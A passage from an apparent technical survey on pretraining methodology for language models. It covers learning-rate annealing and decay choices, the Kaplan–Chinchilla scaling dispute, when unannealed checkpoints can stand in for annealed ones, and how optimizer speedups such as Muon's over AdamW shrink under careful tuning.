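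The speedup may also change with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a function of compute instead of a single number. The paper compares transformers, the standard design for language models, with an older design called the LSTM. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as transformers to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. These figures come from the best points along many training curves, and some of those points may not have been annealed endpoints. Speedups from separate improvements also do not simply multiply. In the paper's tests, the product of the individual gains was 21.7, but the improvements together gave only 7.9.

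Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, offer a way to describe this dependence on scale. They start from the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues used for the loss of a model with $N$ parameters, and give each optimizer two factors of its own:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{(\rho_N N)^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(\rho_D D)^{\beta}}$$

In this formula $E$ is the loss that no amount of data or parameters would remove. A $\rho_D$ of 1.2 means the optimizer gets as much from its data as AdamW would from 20 per cent more, and a $\rho_N$ of 1.2 means it behaves like AdamW on a model 20 per cent larger. If $\rho_N$ is 1, the token speedup is $\rho_D$ at every scale. If $\rho_N$ is above 1, the formula implies that the token speedup grows with longer training and shrinks with larger models, which is the pattern Wen and colleagues report for some of the newer optimizers.

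Volkova and colleagues share the other constants between optimizers because separate fits were unstable. When $E$ was fitted separately for each of five optimizers, it ranged from 1.80 to 2.11, although it is supposed to reflect the unpredictability of the text and so should not depend on the optimizer. Very different constants fitted the same losses almost equally well, so comparing two methods by their separately fitted exponents is unreliable.

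### How far to decay

For years the standard learning-rate schedule for language models was a cosine decay to a tenth of the peak. Hoffmann and colleagues had found this slightly better than decaying to zero. Bergsma and colleagues found that decaying to zero is better for runs of compute-optimal length or longer. In their experiments, a 610-million-parameter model trained on 80 tokens per parameter with linear decay to zero reached a lower loss than the same model trained on 200 tokens per parameter with linear decay to a tenth, and used 60 per cent less compute.

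Only part of this saving comes from the lower final rate. Both runs used the same peak rate, which Bergsma and colleagues had chosen by tuning a small model on about 20 tokens per parameter. The best peak rate for decay to a tenth falls as training gets longer, while the best rate for decay to zero hardly changes, so the shared rate put the run at 200 tokens per parameter at a disadvantage. For a 111-million-parameter model trained on 200 tokens per parameter, decaying to zero lowered the loss by 2.8 per cent at the shared peak rate, but by 1.6 per cent when each schedule had its own best rate.

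With both schedules tuned, the 610-million-parameter model at 20 tokens per parameter reached a final loss of 2.571 when the learning rate decayed to zero and 2.591 when it decayed to a tenth of its peak. On the example curve above, a loss reduction of 0.02 at 10 billion tokens corresponds to a speedup of 1.12. A study that decayed the learning rate to zero for its new method and to a tenth for its baseline could therefore report a 12 per cent speedup even if the new method had no effect.

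Decaying to zero did worse at every peak rate tested when the 111-million-parameter model was trained on only 2 tokens per parameter. Bergsma and colleagues explain that a short run still has to move far from its random starting point, so small steps slow it down, while in a long run gradient noise is the main obstacle. They suggest that developers overlooked the benefit of decaying to zero partly because they tested schedules on short runs or at a peak rate tuned for the other schedule.

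The shape of the decay also affects the final loss. At 80 tokens per parameter, linear decay over the whole run gave a final loss 0.84 per cent lower than WSD with a cooldown to zero over the last 22.5 per cent of the steps. So a cooldown branch is a fair endpoint if both arms use one, but it shouldn't be compared with a run that decayed throughout.

Evidence is mixed on whether decaying the learning rate to zero improves benchmark scores. In *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, a model with 1 billion parameters averaged 46.26 after cosine decay to a tenth of the peak rate and 45.88 after cosine decay to zero, although lower final rates had improved the loss in other runs. A linear cooldown to zero scored 46.20, so decaying to zero probably didn't cause the lower score, and differences this small could be due to chance. Bergsma and colleagues found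 a larger difference in favour of zero, 45.0 against 43.5, for their model trained on 200 tokens per parameter.

Neither group measured safety behaviour. Bergsma and colleagues found that models fitted the very last batches of training text unusually well when the learning rate ended at a tenth of its peak or never decayed, but not when it decayed to zero. How strongly safety data affects a model at the end of a run might therefore depend on the learning rate at that point.

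### The dispute between Kaplan and Chinchilla

The best-known dispute about endpoints is over how to divide compute between model size and data. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) recommended spending a tenfold increase in compute on a model 5.5 times larger and a dataset 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended enlarging both about equally, and they attributed the difference partly to Kaplan's use of one schedule length for every run.

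"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" gives good evidence that a badly matched learning-rate schedule raises the loss. The final model was noticeably worse when the cosine schedule was more than about 25 per cent longer than the actual training run. But the paper did not test whether this changes which model size is best.

Porian and colleagues made a series of corrections to Kaplan's procedure. The table gives the exponent $a$ in $N^* \propto C^a$ after each correction, where $N^*$ is the best model size for compute $C$. Hoffmann and colleagues had found an exponent of 0.50, and Kaplan and colleagues had found 0.88, which was later adjusted to 0.73.

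| Procedure | Exponent, RefinedWeb data | Exponent, OpenWebText2 data |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's procedure | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| Also counting the last layer's computation | 0.706 | 0.699 |
| Also shortening warmup for small models | 0.602 | 0.603 |
| Also matching cosine decay to each budget | 0.571 | 0.574 |
| Constant rate, with optimizer settings tuned for each size | 0.497 | 0.518 |

Matching the decay accounts for only 0.03 of a total fall of about 0.34. Each step's contribution may depend on the order of the steps, but the last row does not. Its runs had no decay, and it comes closest to the result of Hoffmann and colleagues.

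Correcting the budget unit made the largest difference. Kaplan's count left out the last layer, which accounts for most of the compute in very small models. For the smallest model Porian and colleagues trained, leaving it out gives 0.3 million parameters instead of 5.2 million. Small models therefore seemed to use far less compute than they did, and runs that were supposed to have equal compute did not. The warmup was a separate problem because it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which was longer than the whole compute-optimal run for some small models.

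*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) independently identified the last-layer count as a cause. It also found that a constant learning rate was enough to recover Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent, though with models of at most 5 million parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* still gives the older explanation, attributing Kaplan's error to measurements taken early in training.

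Annealing still matters in scaling studies. In the experiments of Porian and colleagues, the reduction in loss from decay grew with compute. Constant-rate runs gave nearly the right model size, but a loss forecast based on them would have been too high, and the error would have grown with the budget. The largest model they trained had 901 million parameters, so the finding about model size is less certain at the scale of current systems.

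Later work has mostly supported the equal split. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, altered the parameter counts in the original data in several ways and found that the main results held even when the errors were fairly large. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) reanalysed the same data and obtained exponents of 0.51 for model size and 0.49 for data. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that moving from Kaplan's allocation to Hoffmann's was equivalent to having 3.7 times as much compute by 2023, assuming developers had followed each allocation in turn.

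### Why one Chinchilla ratio is not enough

The better of two methods at the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters may not be better at other ratios, even if the compute-optimal ratio is correct. Decaying the learning rate to zero lost the comparison at 2 tokens per parameter and won it at 20, and the leading optimizer also changed with the ratio in the benchmark by Wen and colleagues. Models can be trained far from the compute-optimal ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* puts Llama 3 8B at about 1,900 tokens per parameter, which is 95 times the Chinchilla ratio.

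Results at a single ratio are also a poor basis for predicting what happens at others, as Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, show. If every run has $D = kN$ for the same $k$, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues becomes

$$L = E + \left(A + Bk^{-\alpha}\right)N^{-\alpha}$$

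The runs then determine only the sum in brackets. Many combinations of $A$ and $B$ fit the runs equally well but give different predictions at other ratios. The real exponents are close, about 0.34 and 0.28 in the original fit, so in practice the two terms are very hard to separate.

The same applies when comparing two arms. If a new method has a lower loss at one ratio, it may use data more efficiently ($\rho_D$ in the notation of Volkova and colleagues) or act like a larger model ($\rho_N$). The first implies a constant token speedup, and the second implies a speedup that grows with longer training. Testing more model sizes at that ratio won't reliably tell them apart.

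Kricheli and colleagues derived a test of whether a set of ratios is varied enough and applied it to 24 published studies. Thirteen failed. The ratios used by Volkova and colleagues (30 to 200 tokens per parameter) and in *MiniCPM* (10 to 60) are also too narrow. The narrow range may help explain *MiniCPM*'s unusual optimum of 192 tokens per parameter. *MiniCPM* attributes this optimum to improvements in model design, but Porian and colleagues used most of the same improvements and still obtained an optimum close to Hoffmann's.

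A fit that fails the test can still be useful. Most of the failures were modest, and Kricheli and colleagues say they leave the division between model size and data weakly determined. Their own experiments used models of only 5 to 77 million parameters. Their most useful result for planning a comparison is that the distance between the lowest and highest ratios matters most, and adding ratios in between helps little. Researchers who can run only a few annealed endpoints per arm should therefore space them widely.

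## When checkpoints that were never annealed can stand in for annealed ones

A sweep over five learning rates, seven batch sizes and nine training lengths has 315 endpoints for each model size, and each endpoint needs its own annealing run. Researchers therefore often skip the annealing and compare checkpoints from the constant-rate phase. The ranking stays the same if annealing would lower every checkpoint's loss by the same amount, or by amounts that vary less than the losses differ between checkpoints. Two large studies tested whether this condition holds and reached opposite conclusions.

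### Two studies that disagree

In *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, von Rütte and colleagues skipped annealing in all 510 runs of their main sweep, because a single run at a constant learning rate gives a loss for every training length. They tested this shortcut on two small models by varying the batch size and learning rate at a fixed token budget, with and without annealing, and by annealing from several points along one run. Annealing lowered the loss by 2.45 per cent, with a 99 per cent confidence interval of ±0.138 percentage points, and barely changed the best batch size and learning rate. They concluded that researchers can safely estimate scaling laws without annealing.

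If annealing reduces every loss by the same percentage, each unannealed loss is about 1.025 times the annealed one. Annealing then can't change the order of the arms, and the gaps between unannealed arms are only about 2.5 per cent too wide. At a loss of 3, the reduction would be about 0.07 and the confidence interval about ±0.004.

Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) revisited this conclusion with ordinary next-token models in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, as groundwork for a European family of open language models. They tried learning rates from 0.00025 to 0.004 and batch sizes from 16 to 1,024, and annealed at a series of lengths up to 300 billion tokens.

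| | Von Rütte and colleagues | Ajroldi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model type | Discrete diffusion | Next-token prediction |
| Model sizes | 25 and 85 million parameters in the annealing test | 48 million to 1.7 billion parameters |
| Optimizer | LaProp, a variant of Adam | AdamW |
| Learning rate for larger models | Scaled down with width | Same set of rates for every size |
| Cooldown | Last 20%, to zero | Last 20%, to 0.00001 |
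| Gain from annealing | Constant, 2.45% | Larger for bigger models, longer runs, higher rates and smaller batches |
| Best learning rate after annealing | Unchanged | Up to about four times higher |

Ajroldi and colleagues also found that smaller batches often did better after annealing, though with exceptions. Both shifts are what the valley model predicts.

### Possible reasons for the disagreement

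The most obvious difference between the two studies is the type of model. A diffusion model learns to restore randomly corrupted text, so its gradients have a source of noise that next-token models lack. But neither study trained both types, and the studies also differ in optimizer and in how they set the learning rate.

The range of model sizes probably isn't the whole explanation. In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained each next-token model twice, once at a constant learning rate and once with cosine decay. Decay lowered the final loss by 0.02 for the 14-million-parameter model and by 0.11 for the 472-million-parameter model. Between 37 and 144 million parameters, the gain rose from 1.2 to 2.3 per cent. A test on two small models could therefore have detected a trend of this size if there was one.

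How the learning rate changes with model size may matter more. In the valley model, the gain from annealing grows with both the number of parameters and the learning rate, so lowering the rate for larger models offsets part of the growth. Von Rütte and colleagues lowered the rate of the main weight matrices in proportion to the model's width, and their gain stayed constant across sizes. The gain grew with size in the other two studies, where Mircea and colleagues lowered the rate by a factor of only 2.7 while the width grew eightfold, and Ajroldi and colleagues compared sizes at identical rates. Something similar may hold for batch size. In the diffusion study, the best learning rate rose with the batch size. A higher learning rate increases the noise and a larger batch reduces it, so tuned settings would tend to have similar gains. None of these studies isolated either effect.

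Von Rütte and colleagues report that the constant gain also held for diffusion models with 3 and 10 billion parameters, but this adds less support than it seems to. They never trained those models to the end at a constant learning rate, and instead estimated the unannealed final losses by extending the loss curves from just before the cooldown.

The search grids also limit what each study could detect. Before annealing, the best learning rate in the OpenEuroLLM runs was always 0.00025, the lowest one tried. The true optimum may be lower still, which would make the shift larger than fourfold. The grid's lower limit can't have created the shift. The main diffusion sweep had only two or three learning rates per batch size, spaced a factor of 1.5 to 2 apart. If the annealing test used a similar grid, it could have missed a moderate shift.

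Training length may contribute too. In one set of experiments in *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws* (2026), the best constant learning rate fell as training got longer, while the best peak rate for a decaying schedule stayed about the same, so the gap between them widened. In another set, both fell, so the pattern depends on the task.

For next-token models trained with AdamW, the OpenEuroLLM result is safer to rely on because it covers far more sizes and lengths, and Mircea and colleagues independently found a gain that grows with model size. The constant 2.45 per cent gain may well be right for diffusion models tuned the way von Rütte and colleagues tuned theirs.

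### What a badly chosen learning rate costs

A fourfold error in the learning rate may raise the annealed loss a lot or hardly at all, depending on how flat that loss is around its minimum. In this invented example, the noise that annealing removes is proportional to the learning rate, and halving the rate from its best value raises the annealed loss by 0.005.

| Peak rate, relative to the best | Extra loss after annealing | Removable noise | Extra loss before annealing |
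|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| 1/2 | 0.005 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| 1/4 | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.050 |
| 1/8 | 0.045 | 0.015 | 0.060 |

A researcher who tunes on unannealed losses would choose a learning rate a quarter of the best one and end up with a final loss 0.02 too high. Annealing the chosen run afterwards doesn't fix this. If a competing method has less removable noise, the same procedure would tune it closer to its best rate, and it could win a comparison of annealed endpoints for that reason alone. A rate that is too low can also mislead a researcher about how far to decay it. Bergsma and colleagues found that at low peak rates, decaying to a tenth of the peak could beat decaying to zero.

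*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the OLMo 2 family of open models, tests how much the peak learning rate matters by training a 7-billion-parameter model at 0.0003, 0.0006, 0.0009 and 0.0012. A run at 0.003 was unstable, and the developers abandoned it. The higher rates gave a lower training loss at first, but the lower rates later overtook them. The run at 0.0003 didn't overtake the run at 0.0006 until well after 200 billion tokens, so a shorter experiment would have favoured the higher rate.

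The developers suspected that annealing would make up for the higher learning rates' worse loss. They took a checkpoint from each run after 300 billion tokens and decayed its learning rate linearly to zero over another 50 billion. For the three higher rates they also tried 100 billion, in case the benefit took longer to appear. All the runs finished with about the same training loss, though the loss for the lowest rate was slightly higher. The table gives average scores on nine multiple-choice benchmarks, and includes results from a later experiment that started after 2 trillion tokens and annealed on higher-quality text.

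| Peak rate | 300 billion tokens, then 50 billion annealing | 300 billion tokens, then 100 billion annealing | 2 trillion tokens, then 100 billion annealing on better text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 62.5 | – | 73.8 |
| 0.0006 | 63.9 | 64.6 | 73.9 |
| 0.0009 | 64.1 | 64.5 | – |
| 0.0012 | 63.6 | 64.2 | – |

The higher rate thus seemed better early in training and worse at 300 billion tokens. Annealing nearly eliminated the difference rather than reversing the ranking, so the earlier gap had little to do with the finished models. An unannealed sweep could therefore have picked any of these four rates without making the finished model much worse.

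Runs with equal averages can still differ in one ability. After annealing on the better text, which included a lot of mathematics, the run with the higher rate scored 2.8 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The developers treat this as a single data point that needs more study.

### Warmup length as a favourable case

Warmup lengths seem much safer to compare without annealing. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, a September 2026 study by Topollai and Choromanska, relies mostly on constant-rate runs, and the researchers checked whether their rankings held after a cooldown. They trained a model with 100 million parameters, using several warmup lengths at each of six peak learning rates. They started cooldowns from five points in training, lowering the learning rate to zero over 5,000 updates, and 128 of these branches finished.

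Warmup lengths were compared only within the same peak learning rate. *Regret* is the final loss of the warmup length that was best before the cooldown, minus the lowest final loss among the warmup lengths tested.

| Updates before cooldown | Pairs in the same order afterwards | Peak rates with the same best warmup | Mean regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 19 of 20 | 6 of 6 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
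| 16,000 | 27 of 31 | 3 of 6 | 0.0014 | 0.0047 |
| 32,000 | 50 of 56 | 4 of 6 | 0.0016 | 0.0088 |
| 64,000 | 49 of 56 | 4 of 6 | 0.0005 | 0.0028 |
| 128,000 | 57 of 60 | 5 of 6 | 0.0000 | 0.0001 |

Altogether, 202 of 223 pairs kept their order. Counting any ties as reversals, this gives a Kendall rank correlation of about 0.81, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The best warmup stayed the same in 22 of 30 cases, and in the other eight it was longer after the cooldown.

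The regret shows the practical risk better than the count of eight changed winners does. Several warmup lengths often had nearly equal losses, so picking the wrong one usually raised the loss by less than 0.002. By comparison, always using a warmup of about 1,000 updates raised it by about 0.014 on average in the constant-rate runs. The largest regret, 0.0088, is more serious because it would correspond to about 5 per cent of the training data on the example curve used earlier for speedups.

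Warmup is a favourable case because the runs had the same optimizer, batch size and peak learning rate when the cooldown began, and at least 2,000 updates had passed since the warmup ended. Their updates should therefore have been about equally noisy. The result doesn't extend to comparing a short warmup at one peak learning rate with a long warmup at another. The study also used a single random seed, and the latest cooldown made up only 4 per cent of training, compared with the usual 10 to 20 per cent.

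### Controls that cost less than a full sweep

Researchers can often keep their constant-rate runs and check the results against annealed runs. Mircea and colleagues studied *loss deceleration*, in which the loss abruptly begins to improve more slowly after roughly 5,000 steps. On logarithmic axes, the loss curve looks like two straight lines joined at a bend. In their constant-rate runs, larger models generally reached the bend at a lower loss and improved faster after it. Because learning-rate schedules had confounded earlier scaling studies, the team repeated the runs with cosine decay and changed nothing else.

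With learning-rate decay, the bend appeared again at every size and larger models still did better on both measures, so the main finding held. The pattern was also cleaner. At a constant rate, the largest model had reached the bend at a loss of 3.16, slightly worse than the next largest at 3.14. With decay, the largest reached it at 3.24 and the next largest at 3.28, which is the expected order. Decay also widened the gap in final loss between the smallest and largest models from 1.08 to 1.17, so the constant-rate runs had understated the benefit of size by about 8 per cent.

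Mircea and colleagues did not repeat their optimizer comparison in this way. They trained a 144-million-parameter model with AdamW and two newer optimizers, AdEMAMix and Muon, and never lowered the learning rate. Muon became unstable after the bend, and they suggest the lack of decay may be the cause. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how Muon would perform after annealing.

When an existing model serves as the baseline, one cooldown branch may be enough. For *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers retrained a model with 1 billion parameters, inserting the material for many experiments into its training data. The original model's cosine schedule was planned for a much longer run. They followed it for 90,000 steps, then lowered the learning rate to zero over the last 10,000. To make the control, they took the original model's checkpoint at step 90,000 and trained it through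 the same decay without the inserted material. The control's schedule matched the retrained model's, and producing it took a tenth of the steps needed to train it from the start.

Unannealed losses can still bias a comparison in which every arm is annealed, if they decide where the annealing starts. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes cooldowns for all eight of its training configurations. Each began at the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss in the constant-rate phase and lasted about 20 per cent as many steps as the run had taken to get there. This is much better than comparing the constant-rate checkpoints, but a noisy arm's unannealed loss may stop falling while the model is still making progress that a cooldown would reveal, so the rule can start that arm's cooldown too early. Starting cooldowns at two or three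 points per arm would test for this.

### A rule for using unannealed checkpoints

Unannealed checkpoints can be used to discard clearly worse arms when the intervention is not expected to change the noise in the updates. All arms should have the same optimizer, batch size, learning rate and weight decay, and either all or none should use averaged weights. Comparisons of warmup length at a fixed peak learning rate meet this condition, and direct evidence supports using unannealed checkpoints for them. Choosing between finalists with similar losses, or estimating a speedup, still requires annealed endpoints.

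Comparisons of learning rates and batch sizes fail the condition, as the OpenEuroLLM runs show. Comparisons of new optimizers fail it too. Xu suggests that one way their rankings could flip is that an optimizer that tolerates a high learning rate may lead during the constant phase, while one that adapts its steps to the gradient's variance gains more from the decay. Comparisons between model sizes will usually get the order right, because the differences are large, but not the size of the gap.

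Changes to the training data and the model's design fall in between, since both affected the annealing gain in the vision-language experiments described earlier. Researchers should check the shortcut on a few branches before relying on it for these changes.

By the earlier condition for a rank flip, the unannealed ranking of two arms is right whenever the gap between their unannealed losses is larger than $|\Delta d|$, the difference in how much annealing lowers their losses. Annealing a few arms gives an estimate of how large $|\Delta d|$ can get, which can then be compared with the gap.

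In an invented example, six data filters have unannealed losses of 3.100, 3.108, 3.125, 3.130, 3.150 and 3.170. The researchers anneal the two leaders and the two other filters most likely to differ in noise, such as those that remove the most and the least text. Annealing lowers the four losses by 0.070, 0.073, 0.066 and 0.068, a range of 0.007, and doubling the range gives a margin of 0.014. The researchers can drop every filter except the two leaders, because the other four trail the best loss by more than this margin. The two leaders already have annealed losses of 3.030 and 3.035.

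Doubling the range roughly allows for having annealed so few arms. Four random draws from a normal distribution span about 2.1 standard deviations on average, so twice their range is nearly three standard deviations of the difference between two arms. If the margin is as large as most of the gaps in the sweep, the shortcut has failed and every serious candidate needs annealing.

The branches should come from the largest model and the longest run in the comparison, because the gain from annealing tends to grow with both. A check at 100 million parameters is weak evidence for a final choice at 7 billion. Repeating one branch with a different random seed also helps, because a difference of 0.005 between two finalists could be chance.

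For safety interventions, the evidence for the shortcut is indirect at best, because these studies measured only loss and general benchmarks. Annealing could leave the ranking of a set of safety filters by loss unchanged but alter their ranking on a safety measure, such as the share of questions about a hazardous subject that each model answers correctly. Anyone who screens filters on unannealed checkpoints should therefore compare the rankings on that measure before and after annealing.

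## Optimizer speedups measured at the end of training

A new optimizer is likely to change the noise that annealing removes, so researchers can't safely rank optimizers on unannealed checkpoints. Several groups have therefore tuned each optimizer separately and compared the optimizers at annealed endpoints. Researchers have tested no other kind of training intervention this directly, although they measured only loss, speed and general benchmarks. In these comparisons, claimed speedups of 2x mostly shrank to between 1.1x and 1.4x. Poorly tuned baselines seem to explain more of the gap between claimed and measured speedups than early measurement does.

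### AdamW and the matrix-based optimizers

AdamW, the usual baseline, rescales the step for each parameter separately. Most of a language model's parameters sit in weight matrices, however, and matrix-based optimizers make use of that structure. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024, keeps a running average $M$ of the gradients for each matrix. The singular value decomposition splits this average into $M = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ hold directions and $\Sigma$ holds the size of the gradient along each of them. Muon discards the sizes and takes the step

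$$\Delta W = -\eta\,UV^\top$$

so a few dominant directions no longer make up most of the step. Computing the decomposition exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates $UV^\top$ with about five rounds of matrix multiplication.

Soap rotates the gradient before rescaling it. It keeps running averages of $GG^\top$ and $G^\top G$, where $G$ is the gradient matrix (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026, *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*). The eigenvectors of these averages define coordinates in which the gradient's rows and columns are nearly uncorrelated. Soap applies Adam's rescaling in those coordinates and rotates the result back. Soap needs much more memory than AdamW and Muon needs less, but both do more arithmetic per step than AdamW.

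### Eleven optimizers, each with its own settings

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, a benchmark by Wen and colleagues, compares AdamW with ten alternatives. Muon, Soap, Kron and Scion are matrix-based. Nesterov AdamW (NAdamW), Mars and Cautious reduce the noise in AdamW's updates, Lion and Adam-mini save memory, and Sophia estimates the curvature of the loss. The benchmark covers models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters, trained for 1 to 8 times the Chinchilla-optimal length.

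In the first of three tuning phases, the researchers varied one setting at a time and kept a change if it lowered the final loss by more than 0.003. They repeated this until no change helped. AdamW alone had eight settings, including learning rate, weight decay, warmup and batch size. This phase covered six combinations of model size and training length.

In the second phase, they retuned only the settings whose best values shifted with model size or training length, using six more combinations of size and length. For AdamW these settings were learning rate, weight decay, warmup and batch size, and for Muon only the learning rate. In the third phase, they fitted formulas to the best values and used them to choose settings for models with 1.2 billion parameters. In a full AdamW sweep at that size and 1× Chinchilla, no settings beat the formula's choice by more than 0.003.

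Up to 520 million parameters, the matrix-based optimizers were typically about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW, measured in tokens, and never more than 1.4 times. The other optimizers averaged less than 1.2. At 1.2 billion parameters, the speedups of Muon, Soap and NAdamW fell to about 1.1. These are the final losses at that size:

| Chinchilla ratio | AdamW | NAdamW | Soap | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
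| 1× | 2.905 | 2.902 | 2.940 | 2.886 |
| 2× | 2.836 | 2.833 | 2.829 | 2.827 |
| 4× | 2.787 | 2.785 | 2.783 | 2.780 |
| 8× | 2.752 | 2.749 | 2.749 | 2.748 |

Soap's loss at 1× does not fit the rest of its column, probably because the extrapolated setting was poor. Muon is ahead at every length, but at 8× its lead is only 0.004. Judging from AdamW's curve, AdamW would need about 10 per cent more tokens to lower its loss by that amount. A speedup of 1.1 is therefore close to the smallest that such a benchmark can detect.

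The difference did not show up in benchmark scores, as expected given its small size. On ten standard tests at 8× Chinchilla, AdamW averaged 67.15, Muon 66.98 and NAdamW 66.70.

Wen and colleagues also report that Soap overtakes Muon in the benchmark when training is long, but the difference is even smaller. At 16× Chinchilla, Soap leads by 0.001 for both the 130-million and the 300-million-parameter model. Muon's early advantage does disappear, but it would be safer to call the two optimizers equal.

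They also fitted separate scaling laws to AdamW and Muon, which predict that Muon will be slightly worse at 7 billion parameters and 1× Chinchilla. The formulas give losses of 2.571 for AdamW and 2.573 for Muon. This gap of 0.002 is smaller than the typical errors of the fits, which are 0.003 and 0.005, and Volkova and colleagues found such separate fits unreliable, so the prediction is weak evidence that Muon's advantage ends at 7 billion parameters.

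The loss curves of different optimizers sometimes crossed more than once as the learning rate fell. Changing a single setting, such as weight decay, could also make a run improve quickly and then level off at a higher loss than other runs. Differences in early learning speed could also explain these curves, but the researchers' advice to compare only final checkpoints is sound either way.

### Where the twofold speedups came from

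Papers introducing or promoting these optimizers had claimed much larger speedups, usually twofold. Wen and colleagues looked for reasons in the earlier set-ups.

Poor tuning of the AdamW baseline is the best-supported explanation for the claimed speedups. The papers on Sophia, Mars, Cautious and two other optimizers used similar baselines, based on the GPT-3 training recipe with a peak learning rate of 0.0006. For a model with 100 million parameters, tuning only the peak learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast, which is as large as the whole claimed gain.

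Tuning can substantially improve even a reasonable starting configuration. For the 300-million-parameter model at 1× Chinchilla, the benchmark's first AdamW configuration reached a loss of 3.298. Doubling the warmup and halving the batch size lowered it to 3.263. Tuned Muon reached 3.224, so its lead over AdamW was 0.039, but it would have been 0.074 against the first configuration.

Early measurement affected at least two of the claims. The Kimi team reported that Muon was twice as fast as AdamW. Part of their evidence came from comparing two mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, before their learning rates had fully decayed. Wen and colleagues think this may have favoured Muon considerably, but they don't estimate by how much. The Kimi team's main scaling experiments also gave AdamW a low learning rate. The paper on SPlus, another optimizer,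 used a constant learning rate throughout training.

Testing at small scale can also affect the measured speedup. SWAN and DION, with claimed speedups of 2× and 3×, were tested on runs shorter than 1× Chinchilla, where matrix-based methods may gain more.

As a rough calculation of how these causes combine, suppose an optimizer is 1.3 times as fast as well-tuned AdamW on small models, and proper tuning makes AdamW 1.5 times as fast. A paper that skipped the tuning would report a speedup of about 2. At 1.2 billion parameters, the real speedup would shrink from 1.3 to 1.1. Early measurement could have added to the reported speedups, but it isn't needed to explain them. How much each cause contributed in each paper is unknown, because Wen and colleagues mostly inferred the causes from the set-ups and did not rerun each experiment with one correction at a time.

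### A second benchmark with different winners

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi trained about 2,900 models for *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) and reached a different ranking. They also annealed their runs, usually with a cosine schedule that ended at a hundredth of the peak learning rate. At 720 million parameters, AdEMAMix (a version of AdamW with an additional, slower running average) and Mars clearly performed best, ahead of Muon. Soap beat AdamW up to roughly 1× Chinchilla but fell behind it in longer runs.

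Wen and colleagues suspect that batch size explains most of the disagreement. Semenov and colleagues' most heavily tuned runs used batches of about 16,000 or 131,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisy gradients, which should favour Mars and AdEMAMix because both average out noise.

This explanation doesn't fit Mars well, because Semenov and colleagues found that Mars did poorly with the smallest batches and improved as batch size grew. The explanation also doesn't account for the 720-million-parameter runs, whose batches of 1 million tokens were as large as many in the other benchmark.

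Learning rates are a better explanation for those runs. Wen and colleagues generally found the best rates for 520 million parameters to be between 0.004 and 0.008, whereas Semenov and colleagues used 0.001 to 0.002 at their larger scale. In a separate sweep by Semenov and colleagues on a 124-million-parameter model, Muon and Soap did best at 0.002, the highest rate tested. Their best rates may therefore be higher, and a search that stops below those rates would rank both methods too low. Wen and colleagues did not test AdEMAMix, so its lead remains unchecked.

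Earlier work had found Soap better than AdamW using settings from a popular codebase, which decayed the learning rate to only a tenth of its peak, used very little weight decay and added a penalty term called z-loss. In one experiment in the second benchmark, Semenov and colleagues decayed the learning rate to a hundredth of its peak, raised weight decay to 0.1 and removed z-loss. AdamW then beat Soap on a model with 583 million parameters at 1× Chinchilla. Incomplete decay probably contributed to the earlier ranking, but the experiment also changed the other settings, so we don't know by how much.

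The best schedule also varied between optimizers. Most did best with cosine decay, Muon did best with WSD, and Soap and Mars did at least as well with linear decay. The differences generally amounted to less than 5 per cent of the compute, but the speedup that remains may be only 10 per cent. Using the same schedule for every optimizer can therefore favour one of them even when all the runs finish.

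### Does the gain really shrink with model size?

The fall from 1.4 to 1.1 matters more than any single speedup because it suggests that the gain could vanish in large models. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) dispute the fall. They found that Muon, Soap and a related optimizer, Shampoo, stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

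Their explanation is that the settings must change with the model's width, the number of values each layer passes on. They tuned each optimizer on the smallest model, then used fixed rules to set the learning rate and weight decay for larger models. Halving or doubling those values gave equal or worse results. With the wrong rules, the gain shrank quickly. Muon's speedup was below 1.1 at 1.4 billion parameters under one rule that works well for AdamW.

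Weight decay shows why the rules differ. In the usual implementation, each step shrinks the weights by the learning rate times the decay coefficient. Qiu and colleagues found that this product should be inversely proportional to width. AdamW's best learning rate already falls with width, so its decay coefficient can stay the same. Muon's best learning rate changes much less, so its coefficient has to decrease as width grows.

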